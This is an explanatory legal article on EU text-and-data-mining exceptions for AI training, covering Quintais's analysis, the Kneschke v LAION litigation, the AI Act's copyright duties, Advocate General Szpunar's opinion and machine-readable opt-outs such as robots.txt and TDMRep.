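# João Pedro Quintais on text-and-data-mining exceptions and opt-outs for AI training

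## The EU rules on text and data mining and the LAION case

Developers train generative AI models on very large collections of text, images and sound, much of it copyrighted by other people. Whether developers can lawfully copy this material in the European Union depends mainly on two copyright exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital material to extract information. The EU adopted them in 2019, in the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the CDSM Directive), about three years before ChatGPT appeared. One exception is for scientific research. The other is open to anyone, including companies, but rightsholders can opt out by reserving the right to mine their works.

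João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar and Associate Professor at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), has written about these exceptions and AI since the EU was drafting its AI legislation. He is co-managing editor of the Kluwer Copyright Blog and a member of the European Copyright Society. His IViR profile, *Dr. J.P. Quintais*, also lists research on copyright territoriality and AI models, and legal research for an EU-funded project on a public content repository that includes AI training data.

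On 9 May 2023, Quintais published a post on the Kluwer blog about the copyright rules in the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that became law in 2024. Once the text was final, he returned to the subject in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2025), published in the journal *Computer Law & Security Review*. He calls the commercial exception probably the best tool that EU copyright law now has for generative AI, but insufficient, mainly because it does little for authors' and performers' pay.

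### Why training needs permission or an exception

Training a model on a photograph or a newspaper article requires copying it. A crawler (a program that visits web pages automatically) downloads the files, and the developer stores them, filters them and runs them through the model. EU copyright law gives rightsholders control over reproduction, including temporary copies, even if no human looks at them. The developer therefore needs either the rightsholder's permission or an exception that covers the copying.

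Some scholars argue that copies made for mining should fall outside copyright altogether, because copyright protects expression and a machine that measures regularities across millions of works doesn't use what any one of them expresses. Quintais thinks this argument is now hard to sustain in the EU. He calls Recital 105 of the AI Act, under which mining protected content requires authorisation unless an exception applies, "another nail in the coffin". Recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles) cannot create duties by themselves, as Quintais insists elsewhere in the same article, so Recital 105 could not settle the question alone. But the CDSM Directive supports the same conclusion, since legislators would hardly have written TDM exceptions to the reproduction right if they had thought that mining never touched that right.

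Szpunar (2026), an Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice, has since come to the same view, concluding that using protected works to train a large language model involves acts of reproduction. Advocates General give reasoned, non-binding opinions before the judges rule. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, of 3 November 2026, concerns *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian dispute over news articles that Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly used in its answers. Its weight on training is limited because Szpunar also found the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, since nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. The judges may well decide the case without ruling on whether training involves reproduction.

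American courts ask whether training is fair use, an open-ended defence, and Quintais counts more than thirty such cases pending in January 2025. Japan exempts uses that do not aim at "enjoyment" of the work, and Israel's Ministry of Justice has issued an opinion that generally accepts machine learning on protected material. In the EU, by contrast, the lawfulness of training depends on fixed conditions, beginning with a statutory definition.

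### The definition of TDM and the two exceptions

Article 2(2) of the CDSM Directive defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. The definition depends on the technique and its aim and has no separate category for machine learning, so lawyers still disagree about how much of a training run it covers. Where it applies, Articles 3 and 4 each permit the copying, but on different terms.

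| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, companies included |
| For what purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Lawful access needed? | Yes | Yes |
| Can rightsholders opt out? | No | Yes, by an express reservation, which must be machine-readable for content publicly available online |
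| German provision | Section 60d of the Copyright Act | Section 44b of the Copyright Act |

The directive defines a research organisation as a body whose main aim is scientific research and which meets not-for-profit or public-interest conditions. Lawful access means that whoever mines a work is entitled to access it, for instance through a subscription or because it is freely available online.

Of the differences in the table, the one on opting out has the largest practical effect. A university can keep mining a newspaper archive after the publisher has reserved its rights, while a company must leave the archive out or buy a licence. A contract clause that forbids mining is also unenforceable against an Article 3 user, whereas parties can contract out of Article 4. But Article 3 requires users to store their copies with an appropriate level of security and, unlike Article 4, does not cover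 computer programs.

Both exceptions are also subject to the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions. An exception must be confined to a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder. Both exceptions cover only reproduction and extraction (taking material out of a protected database), so anyone who publishes the copied works needs another legal basis.

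Each of the 27 member states writes the CDSM Directive's rules on text and data mining into its own law, and Quintais warns that the national versions can differ slightly or even moderately. National courts apply their own country's version, and can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg to interpret the directive if its meaning is in doubt.

### The AI Act's copyright duties

The AI Act also places copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the companies or bodies that put these models on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the CDSM Directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Article 53(1)(d) requires each provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using a template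 from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that monitors compliance with these duties.

Under the AI Act, both duties apply from 2 August 2025, including to open-source models. A provider that breaches them faces administrative fines. The breach is not in itself copyright infringement, so a photographer who wants to stop the copying of a picture still has to sue under national copyright law.

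The duties are also limited to model providers. Quintais compares the model to an engine and the AI system built around it, such as a chatbot, to the car. Organisations that only scrape the web or assemble datasets make neither. He names Common Crawl, which scrapes websites, and LAION, which prepares datasets. They must comply with the CDSM Directive when they mine, but have no duties under Article 53 unless they also provide a model. Quintais considers this a serious gap because a website's opt-out matters mostly when the site is scraped. He finds it hard to see how a model provider could honour an opt-out in data that someone else has already lawfully collected.

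He is even more sceptical about the AI Act's reach abroad. According to Recital 106, providers should respect EU opt-outs even if the mining took place outside the EU, so that nobody gains an advantage in the European market by training under laxer rules. Giuseppe Abbamonte describes this as a condition for entering the market. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can apply to copying abroad if that copying is functionally essential to a model that people then use in the EU.

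Quintais answers that a recital cannot extend the binding article it explains, and that copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens governs it. On his reading, a developer that scrapes and trains entirely outside the EU does not infringe Article 4 by selling the finished model in the EU. He would, however, apply the opt-out rules in full to scraping with a clear connection to EU territory.

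This leaves open the loophole that Recital 106 was meant to close. Quintais would rather close it through the Code of Practice for GPAI models, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can sign to help show compliance with the AI Act. Under the second draft, which he examined for his 2025 article, signatories would make reasonable efforts to check whether the suppliers of third-party datasets had respected opt-outs, wherever the mining took place. He considers such "voluntary extraterritoriality" compatible with EU copyright law and more promising than an obligation based on a recital. However, it depends on providers being willing to sign.

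### Kneschke v LAION

The leading German case on the exceptions involves LAION, a dataset maker of the kind that Article 53 does not cover. LAION is a registered non-profit association that offers datasets, tools and models for machine-learning research. Its dataset LAION-5B is free to download, and commercial developers have also used LAION's material; Quintais gives the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg over a single picture.

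LAION built the dataset in the second half of 2021. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes the procedure. LAION started with an existing American dataset that listed the web addresses of images with short descriptions. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded the poor matches. It recorded the web addresses, descriptions and further metadata for the remaining images in a new table of 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

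The table consists of links and descriptions, with no images. Kneschke complained about the copy LAION made to run the check. According to the translated judgment in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the parties disputed whether LAION deleted the downloaded files afterwards.

The file in question was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph on the website of a stock photo agency that offered licences for it. Since at least 13 January 2021, the agency's terms of use had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content for any purpose, with downloading and scraping among the examples. The clause was in ordinary English prose and did not mention text and data mining. LAION pointed out that it was older than the German provision on opt-outs, so the agency could not have written it with that provision in mind.

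Kneschke asked for an injunction against copying the photograph to create AI training datasets, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. He did not ask the court to rule on models that others had trained on the dataset.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 (case 310 O 227/23). It held that LAION had reproduced the photograph without the necessary consent, but that section 60d, the German version of the research exception, permitted the copy. It did not decide whether section 44b, the general exception, also permitted it, but said the agency's terms might well amount to a valid opt-out. Quintais described the judgment as probably the first in the EU on the new TDM exceptions that is relevant to AI.

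The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 (case 5 U 104/24). It agreed with the lower court that section 60d applied, and held that section 44b did too, because Kneschke had not shown that the agency's reservation was machine-readable in 2021. The title of a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, is broader than the dispute, which concerned a copy downloaded for a dataset before any model had been trained on it. The court gave leave for a further appeal.

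The case (I ZR 281/25) is now before the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that the download was a reproduction and stressed that only the dataset was at issue, not what others later used it for. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one image with one caption is not data mining, because mining requires analysing large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

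Koch also explained that if the European directive leaves questions open, his court must refer them to the Court of Justice before it can decide the claim. The court had not yet ruled in early December 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a German news item of 23 November, gives 17 December as the date of the decision, which could be a final judgment or a referral to the Court of Justice.

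## Whether an exception covers generative AI training

*Kneschke v LAION* concerns a single download for a dataset. The developer of a generative model makes far more copies, often in several countries, and needs a lawful basis for each copy. Article 3 or Article 4 can supply that basis only if EU law governs the copying.

### Where the copying happened

Quintais bases his view that EU copyright law does not reach training abroad partly on the Rome II Regulation, which determines the applicable law for claims outside contract. Article 8 requires courts to judge an infringement by the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. He also answers Recital 106 of the AI Act by citing the Court of Justice, which has consistently held that recitals do not create rights or duties. Even if a national law made the recital binding, he adds, the authorities would be in the odd position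 of fining a provider for breaking copyright rules that it had in fact respected.

Rosati argues the contrary, that EU law can reach foreign copying if it is functionally essential to a model used in the EU, and draws on Court of Justice rulings about where an infringement takes place. Quintais answers that copying works and releasing a finished model are separate acts in both copyright law and the AI Act, and that functional interpretation cannot merge them. His argument is stronger on the law as it stands, because a reproduction is complete once the copy exists, while on Rosati's test its legality could depend on where the developer decides to sell a model years later. But the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert has proposed applying the AI Act's copyright duty to providers that scrape websites hosted on servers in the EU, and Quintais thinks that ordinary territoriality arguably leads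 to the same result. Foreign developers that crawl the whole web could therefore still be covered, because they will reach many such servers.

### Whether training is text and data mining

If EU law governs the copying, the exceptions apply only to copies made for TDM. Quintais calls it "mostly settled" that the definition of TDM covers training in a broad sense, including pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from very large amounts of general data. He points to the broad wording of Article 2(2), which covers "any" analytical technique and gives an open-ended list of results.

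That description fits training. A program that trains a language model, for example, predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the original and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights record mostly statistical regularities across the whole collection.

Quintais also relies on Recital 105 of the AI Act, in which the legislators describe TDM techniques as a way of developing generative models and refer to Articles 3 and 4 of the directive. Recital 105 supports a reading that the directive's wording already allows. He gives Recital 106 little weight because it would add a territorial scope that he cannot find in any binding article. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which is binding, also supports his reading, since its duty to respect TDM opt-outs would be strange if no part of making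 a model counted as TDM.

Tim Dornis rejects this view in the article *The Training of Generative AI Is Not Text and Data Mining*. Quintais finds Dornis's position "difficult to square" with the legislation, but he answers it in one sentence, and it deserves a longer answer.

One argument that the exception does not cover generative AI training is based on the definition of text and data mining, which requires that text and data be analysed "in order to generate information". A researcher who mines medical papers wants to know which drugs interact, whereas the developer of an image generator wants a machine that makes pictures and will probably never look at the correlations found in training. Someone making this argument can add that the machine is valuable because it has absorbed how photographers and illustrators express themselves, and copyright protects expression.

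The point about purpose is weak because the definition sets no condition on what the miner does with the information afterwards. An investment fund that mines news reports to find profitable trades is still mining. Weights are also information, even if nobody can read them directly.

The point about expression is stronger, since a model that can reproduce a passage has retained more than facts about language. However, that is a reason to consider such models separately, and it does not show that training in general is not analysis. Dornis's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Article 53(1)(c), unless scraping counts as TDM and training does not. On that reading, developers could collect works under Article 4 but would need permission for the analysis they collected them for. The legislators of 2019 may not have had image generators in mind, but that is a better argument for amending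 the directive than for reading "any automated analytical technique" narrowly.

Quintais leaves open whether *every* copy made in building a model is a copy for TDM. Abbamonte thinks so. Rosati replies that the AI Act does not support such a broad conclusion, and that some later copies, such as those connected with searching a dataset and retrieving items from it, may fall outside the exceptions.

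Rosati's caution fits the text better. Article 4 permits reproductions "for the purposes of text and data mining", so each copy must serve that purpose. A developer has that purpose when it downloads a photograph, compares it with its caption or runs it through the model, but not when it keeps the photographs as a picture library for its designers. Under Article 4(2), it may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.

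The finished model is harder to classify. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and Quintais considers it unsettled whether a model can memorise so much that it contains unauthorised copies. If it can, its developer would have to explain how keeping a copy in a commercial product, where users may be able to retrieve it, still serves the analysis.

Official support for the broad reading is growing, though little of it concerns training directly. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has treated large-scale scraping and indexing as TDM under Article 4. This supports the view that collecting the data is mining, but is less relevant to what developers do with the data afterward. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the European Commission, insists that the exception benefits AI training, according to the think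 tank CEPA, but the Commission's view does not bind the courts. CEPA also reports that the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers license copyrighted content.

### Publishing a dataset or an output

Both exceptions cover only reproduction and extraction, so neither permits a developer to show the works to other people. Someone who offers a dataset containing the photographs themselves for download needs the photographers' permission or another exception. LAION's dataset consists mostly of links. A link is not a protected work, but posting one can amount to communicating the linked work to the public. Quintais summarises the case law as permitting a link only if the content is freely available online with the rightsholder's permission and the link does not circumvent a technical restriction such as a paywall. He thinks some contractual restrictions arguably count too.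 Kneschke's photograph appeared as a preview on the agency's website, so linking to it is probably permissible unless a court decides that the agency's ban on bots is such a restriction.

If a chatbot's answer reproduces a recognisable part of an article, the provider may be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, parody or pastiche, but Quintais thinks there has been too little research on how they apply to AI output.

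Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* concentrates on chatbots that retrieve news articles while answering a question. The Court of Justice of the EU summarises his advice in a Spanish press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He advises that the provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or a similar barrier, or if the answer follows the article's form of expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that merely relates the facts does not infringe that right.

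### Who counts as a research organisation

Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, so it matters a great deal who counts as a research organisation. *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) goes through the conditions.

A research organisation may be a university, a research institute or "any other entity", including a hospital that does research. Its primary goal must be scientific research, or education that also involves research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or carry out a public-interest mission that a member state recognises, for instance through public funding. No company with a decisive influence over the organisation may have preferential access to its results. Ordinary partnerships with business are allowed, and the organisation may use its private partner's technology to do the mining.

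The Hamburg Regional Court treated LAION's creation of the dataset as scientific research and regarded its non-commercial character as decisive. Companies later used the dataset to train commercial models, but the court considered this irrelevant to LAION's purpose. Some of LAION's members also did paid work for such companies, but the court did not attribute the companies' activities to LAION on that basis.

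Quintais reports this reasoning without saying whether he agrees with it. He does criticise the definition of "research organisation", which he finds complex and open to different national versions. He wants courts to treat the term as an autonomous concept of EU law, with one meaning in every member state, and thinks the Court of Justice may have to settle that meaning. The status also matters beyond copyright because, in his view, the AI Act largely exempts mining that falls under Article 3.

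The Hamburg court's reading of commercial use is sound. The conditions concern how an organisation pays for its research and who controls it. Companies often exploit published university research, and this does not mean the university was acting commercially. The court's treatment of the dataset as research is easier to challenge. A table of links and captions contains no finding, and the court had to accept that preparing for other people's research is itself research. If that is enough, many free training datasets from non-profit bodies will qualify.

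Commercial developers can then benefit from copying that they could not have done themselves. The benefit is limited when the dataset is a table of links, like LAION's. A company that downloads the table receives no photographs and has to fetch them again from the listed addresses. It needs Article 4 for those copies, so it must respect opt-outs. It still gets the results of LAION's sorting and checking for free, and LAION could do that work without regard to opt-outs. The condition about preferential access doesn't prevent this, since the dataset is free to everyone.

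Finished models may be a bigger gap. Suppose a university trains a model under Article 3 on works whose owners have opted out, and a company later brings the model to market. Quintais points out that the AI Act's research exclusion does not protect models later made available on the market or modified versions later commercialised, and he would assess such cases one by one. But the exclusion concerns duties under the AI Act, and his account of Article 3 seems to imply that the university's training copies were lawful when it made them. A photographer who had opted out could then complain about the company's use only on some other ground, for instance that the model itself contains a copy of the photograph.

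### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, but it is poorly suited to a ruling on training. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals funded by advertising. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the article the company used as its example, which was about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini for a summary and received one that included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned. That exchange concerns the chatbot's response to a request and provides no evidence of how Google trained the model.

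Like Company also confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in its articles. It relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right that covers internet services' online use of press publications. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary, Szpunar thinks training is not such a use. This is his second reason for calling the training questions hypothetical, besides the lack of evidence that Google trained on these articles. If the judges agree, a publisher that wants to challenge training will need copyright in the articles or some other right.

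Szpunar nevertheless answers the questions for completeness, concluding that the TDM exception generally permits training a large language model on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers would still need lawful access and could not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers). Rijo adds that publishers could still opt out.

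Szpunar then checks this reading against each part of the three-step test and finds that the test does not call for a different interpretation.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic article about the same case, reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that AI outputs can substitute for the original works and so affect their normal exploitation, and that the test rules out applying the TDM exception to generative uses. The exception never covered outputs, so a publisher can still sue over one that copies a particular article, which addresses part of this concern.

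But substitution can also happen without any such copy. A magazine that generates its illustrations may stop buying stock photographs, even though no generated picture resembles any one of them. Article 4's main protection against that kind of harm is the opt-out, which lets the photographer refuse or ask for a fee. So Szpunar's reading is easier to defend if opting out works in practice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts a related premise, that publishers can bargain. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and writes that no competition authority has found this central one to be true.

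Szpunar warns that his views on the hypothetical matters, which include training outside the EU, are sometimes only provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had urged the Court to be cautious with this case. Quintais belongs to the society but is not a listed author of the comment.

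The judges had not ruled by early December 2026. Quintais does not appear to have commented publicly on the opinion, but it supports what he wrote in early 2025 about the breadth of the TDM definition. A court will probably need a case with evidence of how a developer built its model to answer his question about whether every copy qualifies.

### Three examples

Quintais has not discussed the following examples, and the results are inferences from his positions.

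Suppose a company in Lyon scrapes news sites and trains a chatbot on servers in France. The copying happens in the EU, and the downloads and training copies are made for TDM. The company operates for its shareholders' profit, so it cannot rely on Article 3. Under France's version of Article 4, it may use each news article to which it had lawful access, unless the publisher has validly opted out. If it also keeps the articles in a searchable store so that the chatbot can retrieve them while answering, Rosati would exclude those copies from the exception, while Quintais leaves the question open.

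If a company in California scrapes the whole web and trains its model there, EU copyright law does not apply to its copies of pages hosted outside the EU, even if it later sells the model in Europe. For pages on servers in the EU, Quintais would probably require the company to respect opt-outs. On Rosati's view, however, EU law could apply to all the copying if it was functionally essential to the model. The company also faces a risk if the model has memorised protected works, because installing it on a European server might create new copies inside the EU.

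A non-profit association in Hamburg downloads images, checks them against their captions and publishes a table of links. The Hamburg courts' reasoning would treat this as text and data mining for scientific research, so Article 3 applies unless a company both controls the association and gets its results on preferential terms. If Article 3 applies, opt-outs don't affect the association's own copies. The Federal Court of Justice could still disagree in *Kneschke v LAION*, and the association would then have to rely on Article 4 and check for opt-outs before downloading anything. A company that trains on the images in the table has to do this even if Article 3 covers the association.

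## What counts as a valid machine-readable opt-out

A developer that relies on Article 4 must leave out every work whose rightsholder has validly opted out. Under Article 4(3), rightsholders must reserve the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. The words "such as" make machine-readable means one example of an appropriate manner, but Recital 18 treats them as the only appropriate means for online content, "including metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough.

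National legislators have implemented the directive's opt-out rule differently, as Lawenda (2026) shows for five countries in *Who sets the consent signal?*. In Germany, a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable, and Poland also requires metadata. Slovakia requires no particular form, although Slovak courts must interpret their law in line with the directive.

### The Hamburg Regional Court's remark

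The Hamburg Regional Court decided *Kneschke v LAION* on the research exception, so it discussed the stock agency's ban on bots only in a non-binding remark (obiter dictum). It leaned towards accepting a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable, but acknowledged that most legal commentators seemed to disagree.

In Pesch's translation, the court reasons from the rule's purpose, which was to let crawlers check for reservations automatically. A program must therefore be able to understand the reservation as well as load the text. Whether it can depends on the technology available when the developer uses the work. The judges cited the AI Act's reference to "state-of-the-art technologies" for identifying opt-outs, which in their view include AI programs that understand ordinary text. They also found it contradictory to let developers build ever better language models under the exception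 while excusing them from using such models to read a refusal.

Some commentators call this circular, because a program that analyses a website's terms is itself mining, so the developer would need the exception to find out whether the exception applies. The court answered that only copying needs permission, and that a crawler checking for reservations might make only transient copies, which a separate exception covers. Others point out that EU legislation on public-sector data uses "machine-readable" more narrowly. The court doubted that the term means the same in both laws, since that legislation concerns what public authorities must publish, while Article 4(3) balances the interests of miners and rightsholders.

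The judges did not decide whether suitable software existed in 2021, because Kneschke had named only services available in 2023. They suspected that LAION had such software, since its program compared pictures with captions and so had to process text. This inference is weak, because scoring how well a caption fits a picture is much easier than working out whether a ban on bots covers data mining.

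### Quintais's objection

Quintais thinks the court's conclusion is contrary to Recital 18. In his view, website terms are an appropriate way to opt out only if they are also machine-readable, which should involve further requirements for format, metadata, clarity and rights information. He adds that the AI Act aims at technical standards for opt-outs, which will clearly go beyond a sentence in a website's terms. He writes that the court applied "Article 3", evidently a slip for Article 4(3), since Article 3 has no opt-out.

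Recital 18 supports Quintais less firmly than he suggests, because it lists terms and conditions as one kind of machine-readable means. He may be right that this covers only terms with some technical layer, or the legislators may have thought ordinary terms were enough. His reading would give the machine-readability condition some effect, since almost any text on a web page would otherwise qualify. But the recital lists metadata as a separate example, so requiring terms to contain metadata as well goes further than the directive, though not further than Polish law.

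Both sides can draw on the AI Act's reference to "state-of-the-art technologies". Quintais reads it as a call for technical standards and points to Article 53(4), which lets providers demonstrate compliance through a European harmonised standard. The court can reply that nobody needs advanced technology to read a standardised signal. However, the AI Act's duty concerns how model providers find reservations that are already valid under Article 4(3). It does not settle what makes them valid, and it does not bind other miners.

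The court's factual premise has become stronger since 2021. Lawenda sampled 8,000 sites with terms pages in each of the five countries and scanned those pages for refusals of mining or AI training. A language model confirmed 54 of the 59 flagged pages. A large developer can do the same, since Lawenda worked alone and without funding. But his scan looked for statements about mining or AI training, and the clause in Kneschke's case banned automated programs without mentioning either. Quintais's demand for clarity is therefore easier to defend than his demand for metadata.

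### The appeal judgment

The Higher Regional Court also applied the general exception, so it had to decide whether the agency's clause was a valid opt-out. Like Quintais, it found the prose insufficient, but on narrower grounds. As Paul Keller explains in Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court asked whether software could interpret the text well enough to exclude the protected content automatically. It judged this by the technology of late 2021, before language models that could do so were widely available. It also noted that the clause did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to work out whether the ban covered mining.

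The burden of proof also mattered. According to Bird & Bird, a developer must generally prove that no opt-out exists, but if one exists, the rightsholder must prove that it was machine-readable at the time of use. Kneschke argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool in 2021, but too late for the court to consider it. The judges did not decide whether developers must write their own software if standard tools fail.

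The ruling therefore does not settle the law for later scraping. The court said that any technology could meet the requirement and did not adopt Quintais's list of conditions. Keller doubts that a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025. An opt-out written in ordinary language that had no effect in 2021 may be valid in 2026, so a developer that scrapes a site again would have to check it again. In their January 2026 *EU copyright law roundup* for Wolters Kluwer, Quintais and Alina Trapova note the appeal ruling and refer readers to Keller's analysis.

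Other national courts also disagree. The Amsterdam District Court held in 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, but it did not prescribe a single standard. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on scraping or mining that appeared in a publicly accessible web policy. Wolters Kluwer points out that neither case concerned AI training.

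The EU Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, reported after the hearing at Germany's Federal Court of Justice that the German judges were poised to refer the LAION case to the EU court, with machine-readable opt-outs among the issues. The EU court is less likely to settle the matter in *Like Company v Google*, because Szpunar's opinion in that case has no section on the form of opt-outs.

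### Work, copy or page

Quintais lists, but does not answer, several questions that remain even when an opt-out is perfectly readable. One is whether the opt-out applies to the work or to each digital copy. Suppose an agency reserves the rights in a photograph, and a newspaper with a licence publishes it on a site without a reservation. If the opt-out covers the work, a developer that finds the photograph on the newspaper's site has to recognise it and leave it out. If it covers only the agency's copy, the photographer loses control whenever a licensee forgets to opt out.

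Article 4(3) refers to the use of works, which favours the first reading. But a crawler that finds a copy of a work on one website won't detect an opt-out placed on another. A registry could help, and Quintais thinks the AI Act points towards a more general approach, possibly linked to public registry infrastructure. Such a registry would need reliable ownership metadata, and he describes the existing metadata as poor.

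He also asks whether a rightsholder can opt out at any moment during training or only while the content is online and a crawler can collect it. The appeal court's focus on the time of use suggests that a later opt-out does not make an earlier download unlawful. But if the developer copies the stored file again for a new model, the rightsholder could argue that this is a new reproduction and the later opt-out applies to it.

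A related problem is whether the opt-out applies to the source page or the training data. A reservation on a web page can easily get lost when somebody moves the file into a dataset. A reservation field in the dataset would preserve it, but later users would still have to know whether the rightsholder had since changed it.

### Four kinds of reservation

Quintais assesses two of the four kinds of reservation in the table. The verdicts on the other two, robots.txt and TDMRep, are inferences from his criteria. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that crawlers, usually named individually, should avoid. TDMRep is a protocol designed for mining reservations. A site can place these reservations in a file, in a page's metadata or in the technical header sent with a page.

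| Reservation | Format | Clarity and rights information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in terms of use | Ordinary prose | Depends on the wording | Not valid unless also machine-readable (Quintais) |
| robots.txt | Standard instructions for crawlers | Clear about access, but usually silent on mining and on who owns the rights | Probably valid against the crawlers it covers (inferred) |
| TDMRep | Dedicated machine-readable signal | Expressly reserves mining and can link to a policy with rights information | Valid (inferred) |
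| Collecting society's public declaration | Usually prose on the society's own website | Covers a repertoire, often without identifying each work | Mostly not "appropriate" (Quintais) |

It is uncertain whether robots.txt counts as a valid opt-out. Quintais lists Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting for Google's AI training, among well-known ways to opt out, but doubts that existing approaches will meet the AI Act's eventual requirements. The Budapest Court of Appeal has treated robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. According to Lawenda, the Amsterdam court found a file insufficient when it excluded only certain AI crawlers, which left the others without an instruction.

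Quintais's examples of public declarations come from collecting societies such as SACEM and Buma/Stemra, and from Sony Music. He accepts that such declarations may be useful as political signals. The German music society GEMA has gone further. According to a Munich judgment in its case against OpenAI (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), GEMA changed its contracts in 2022 to obtain its members' authority to declare reservations. Its 2023 tariff terms also require licensees that use music online to declare a reservation. If they do so in machine-readable form, crawlers can find the reservation on the same sites as the music, which would fit Quintais's criteria much better. In a second case (Gesetze Bayern, 2026), GEMA had declared a reservation in the legal notice on its own website, which is closer to what he rejects.

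### The Code of Practice and the missing list

Quintais points out that legislators aimed the directive's opt-out mainly at website owners and those who scrape their sites. An opt-out standard developed under the AI Act for model providers would therefore not cover scrapers such as Common Crawl.

Under Measure 1.3 of the final Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, signatories that crawl the web, or have others crawl it for them, commit to following robots.txt. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted, or that are state of the art and that rightsholders widely use. Rightsholders can still effectively reserve their rights by other appropriate means.

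The second draft of the Code included a commitment to check whether third-party datasets respected opt-outs. This was the part that addressed Quintais's concern about scrapers and dataset makers, but the final Code dropped it. Measure 1.3 applies to web crawling, so it does not cover a signatory that downloads an existing dataset from an independent organisation.

The European Commission consulted on a list of agreed opt-out protocols from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. Lawenda reports that it had not published the list by October 2026. Opt-outs need agreed terms as well as file formats. Keller notes on the Wolters Kluwer blog that the directive defines text and data mining, but that many narrower terms have no shared definition. A publisher that wants to allow AI search but refuse training needs developers to understand both terms as it does.

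### Regulatory spill-over

A breach of the AI Act's opt-out duty is not in itself copyright infringement, but Quintais expects "regulatory spill-over" between the two laws. He argues that a provider that complies with the AI Act's copyright duties will probably benefit from a presumption that it also met Article 4's conditions on lawful access and opt-outs. Breaching those duties does not necessarily suggest that a provider failed to meet the conditions. It might, for example, publish an inadequate summary of its training data although nothing suggests that it used unlawful sources. Quintais calls the relationship between the two laws "trickier" for opt-outs.

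The spill-over could also help rightsholders. Quintais thinks the published training summary may show which sources a provider used, and possibly when, which would help establish whether the provider respected the opt-outs in force at the time. A court that finds infringement can issue an injunction, which he considers potentially more threatening than damages in the EU because it might force a provider to withdraw or destroy a model. He cautions that methods for removing particular data's influence from a model are still undeveloped, and that courts would have to consider whether such an order was proportionate.

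The final Code weakens the part of his argument that favours providers. Its first recital specifies that adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with EU copyright law. A provider could follow every robots.txt file, as the Code requires, and still infringe copyright by ignoring a valid reservation in another form. A court might treat adherence as evidence of care, but the Code gives the court no reason to presume that the provider respected every opt-out.

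### How websites opt out in practice

Lawenda measured how often websites use these signals. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived from Common Crawl and reached 3,445,751 sites. For each site he collected the robots.txt file, the home page's metadata and several other files that can carry an opt-out. He then compared the files with the templates of hosting companies and shop platforms to find out who had written them. A language model labelled 300 sites as opting out or not, without seeing his classifications, and its labels matched his in 299 cases.

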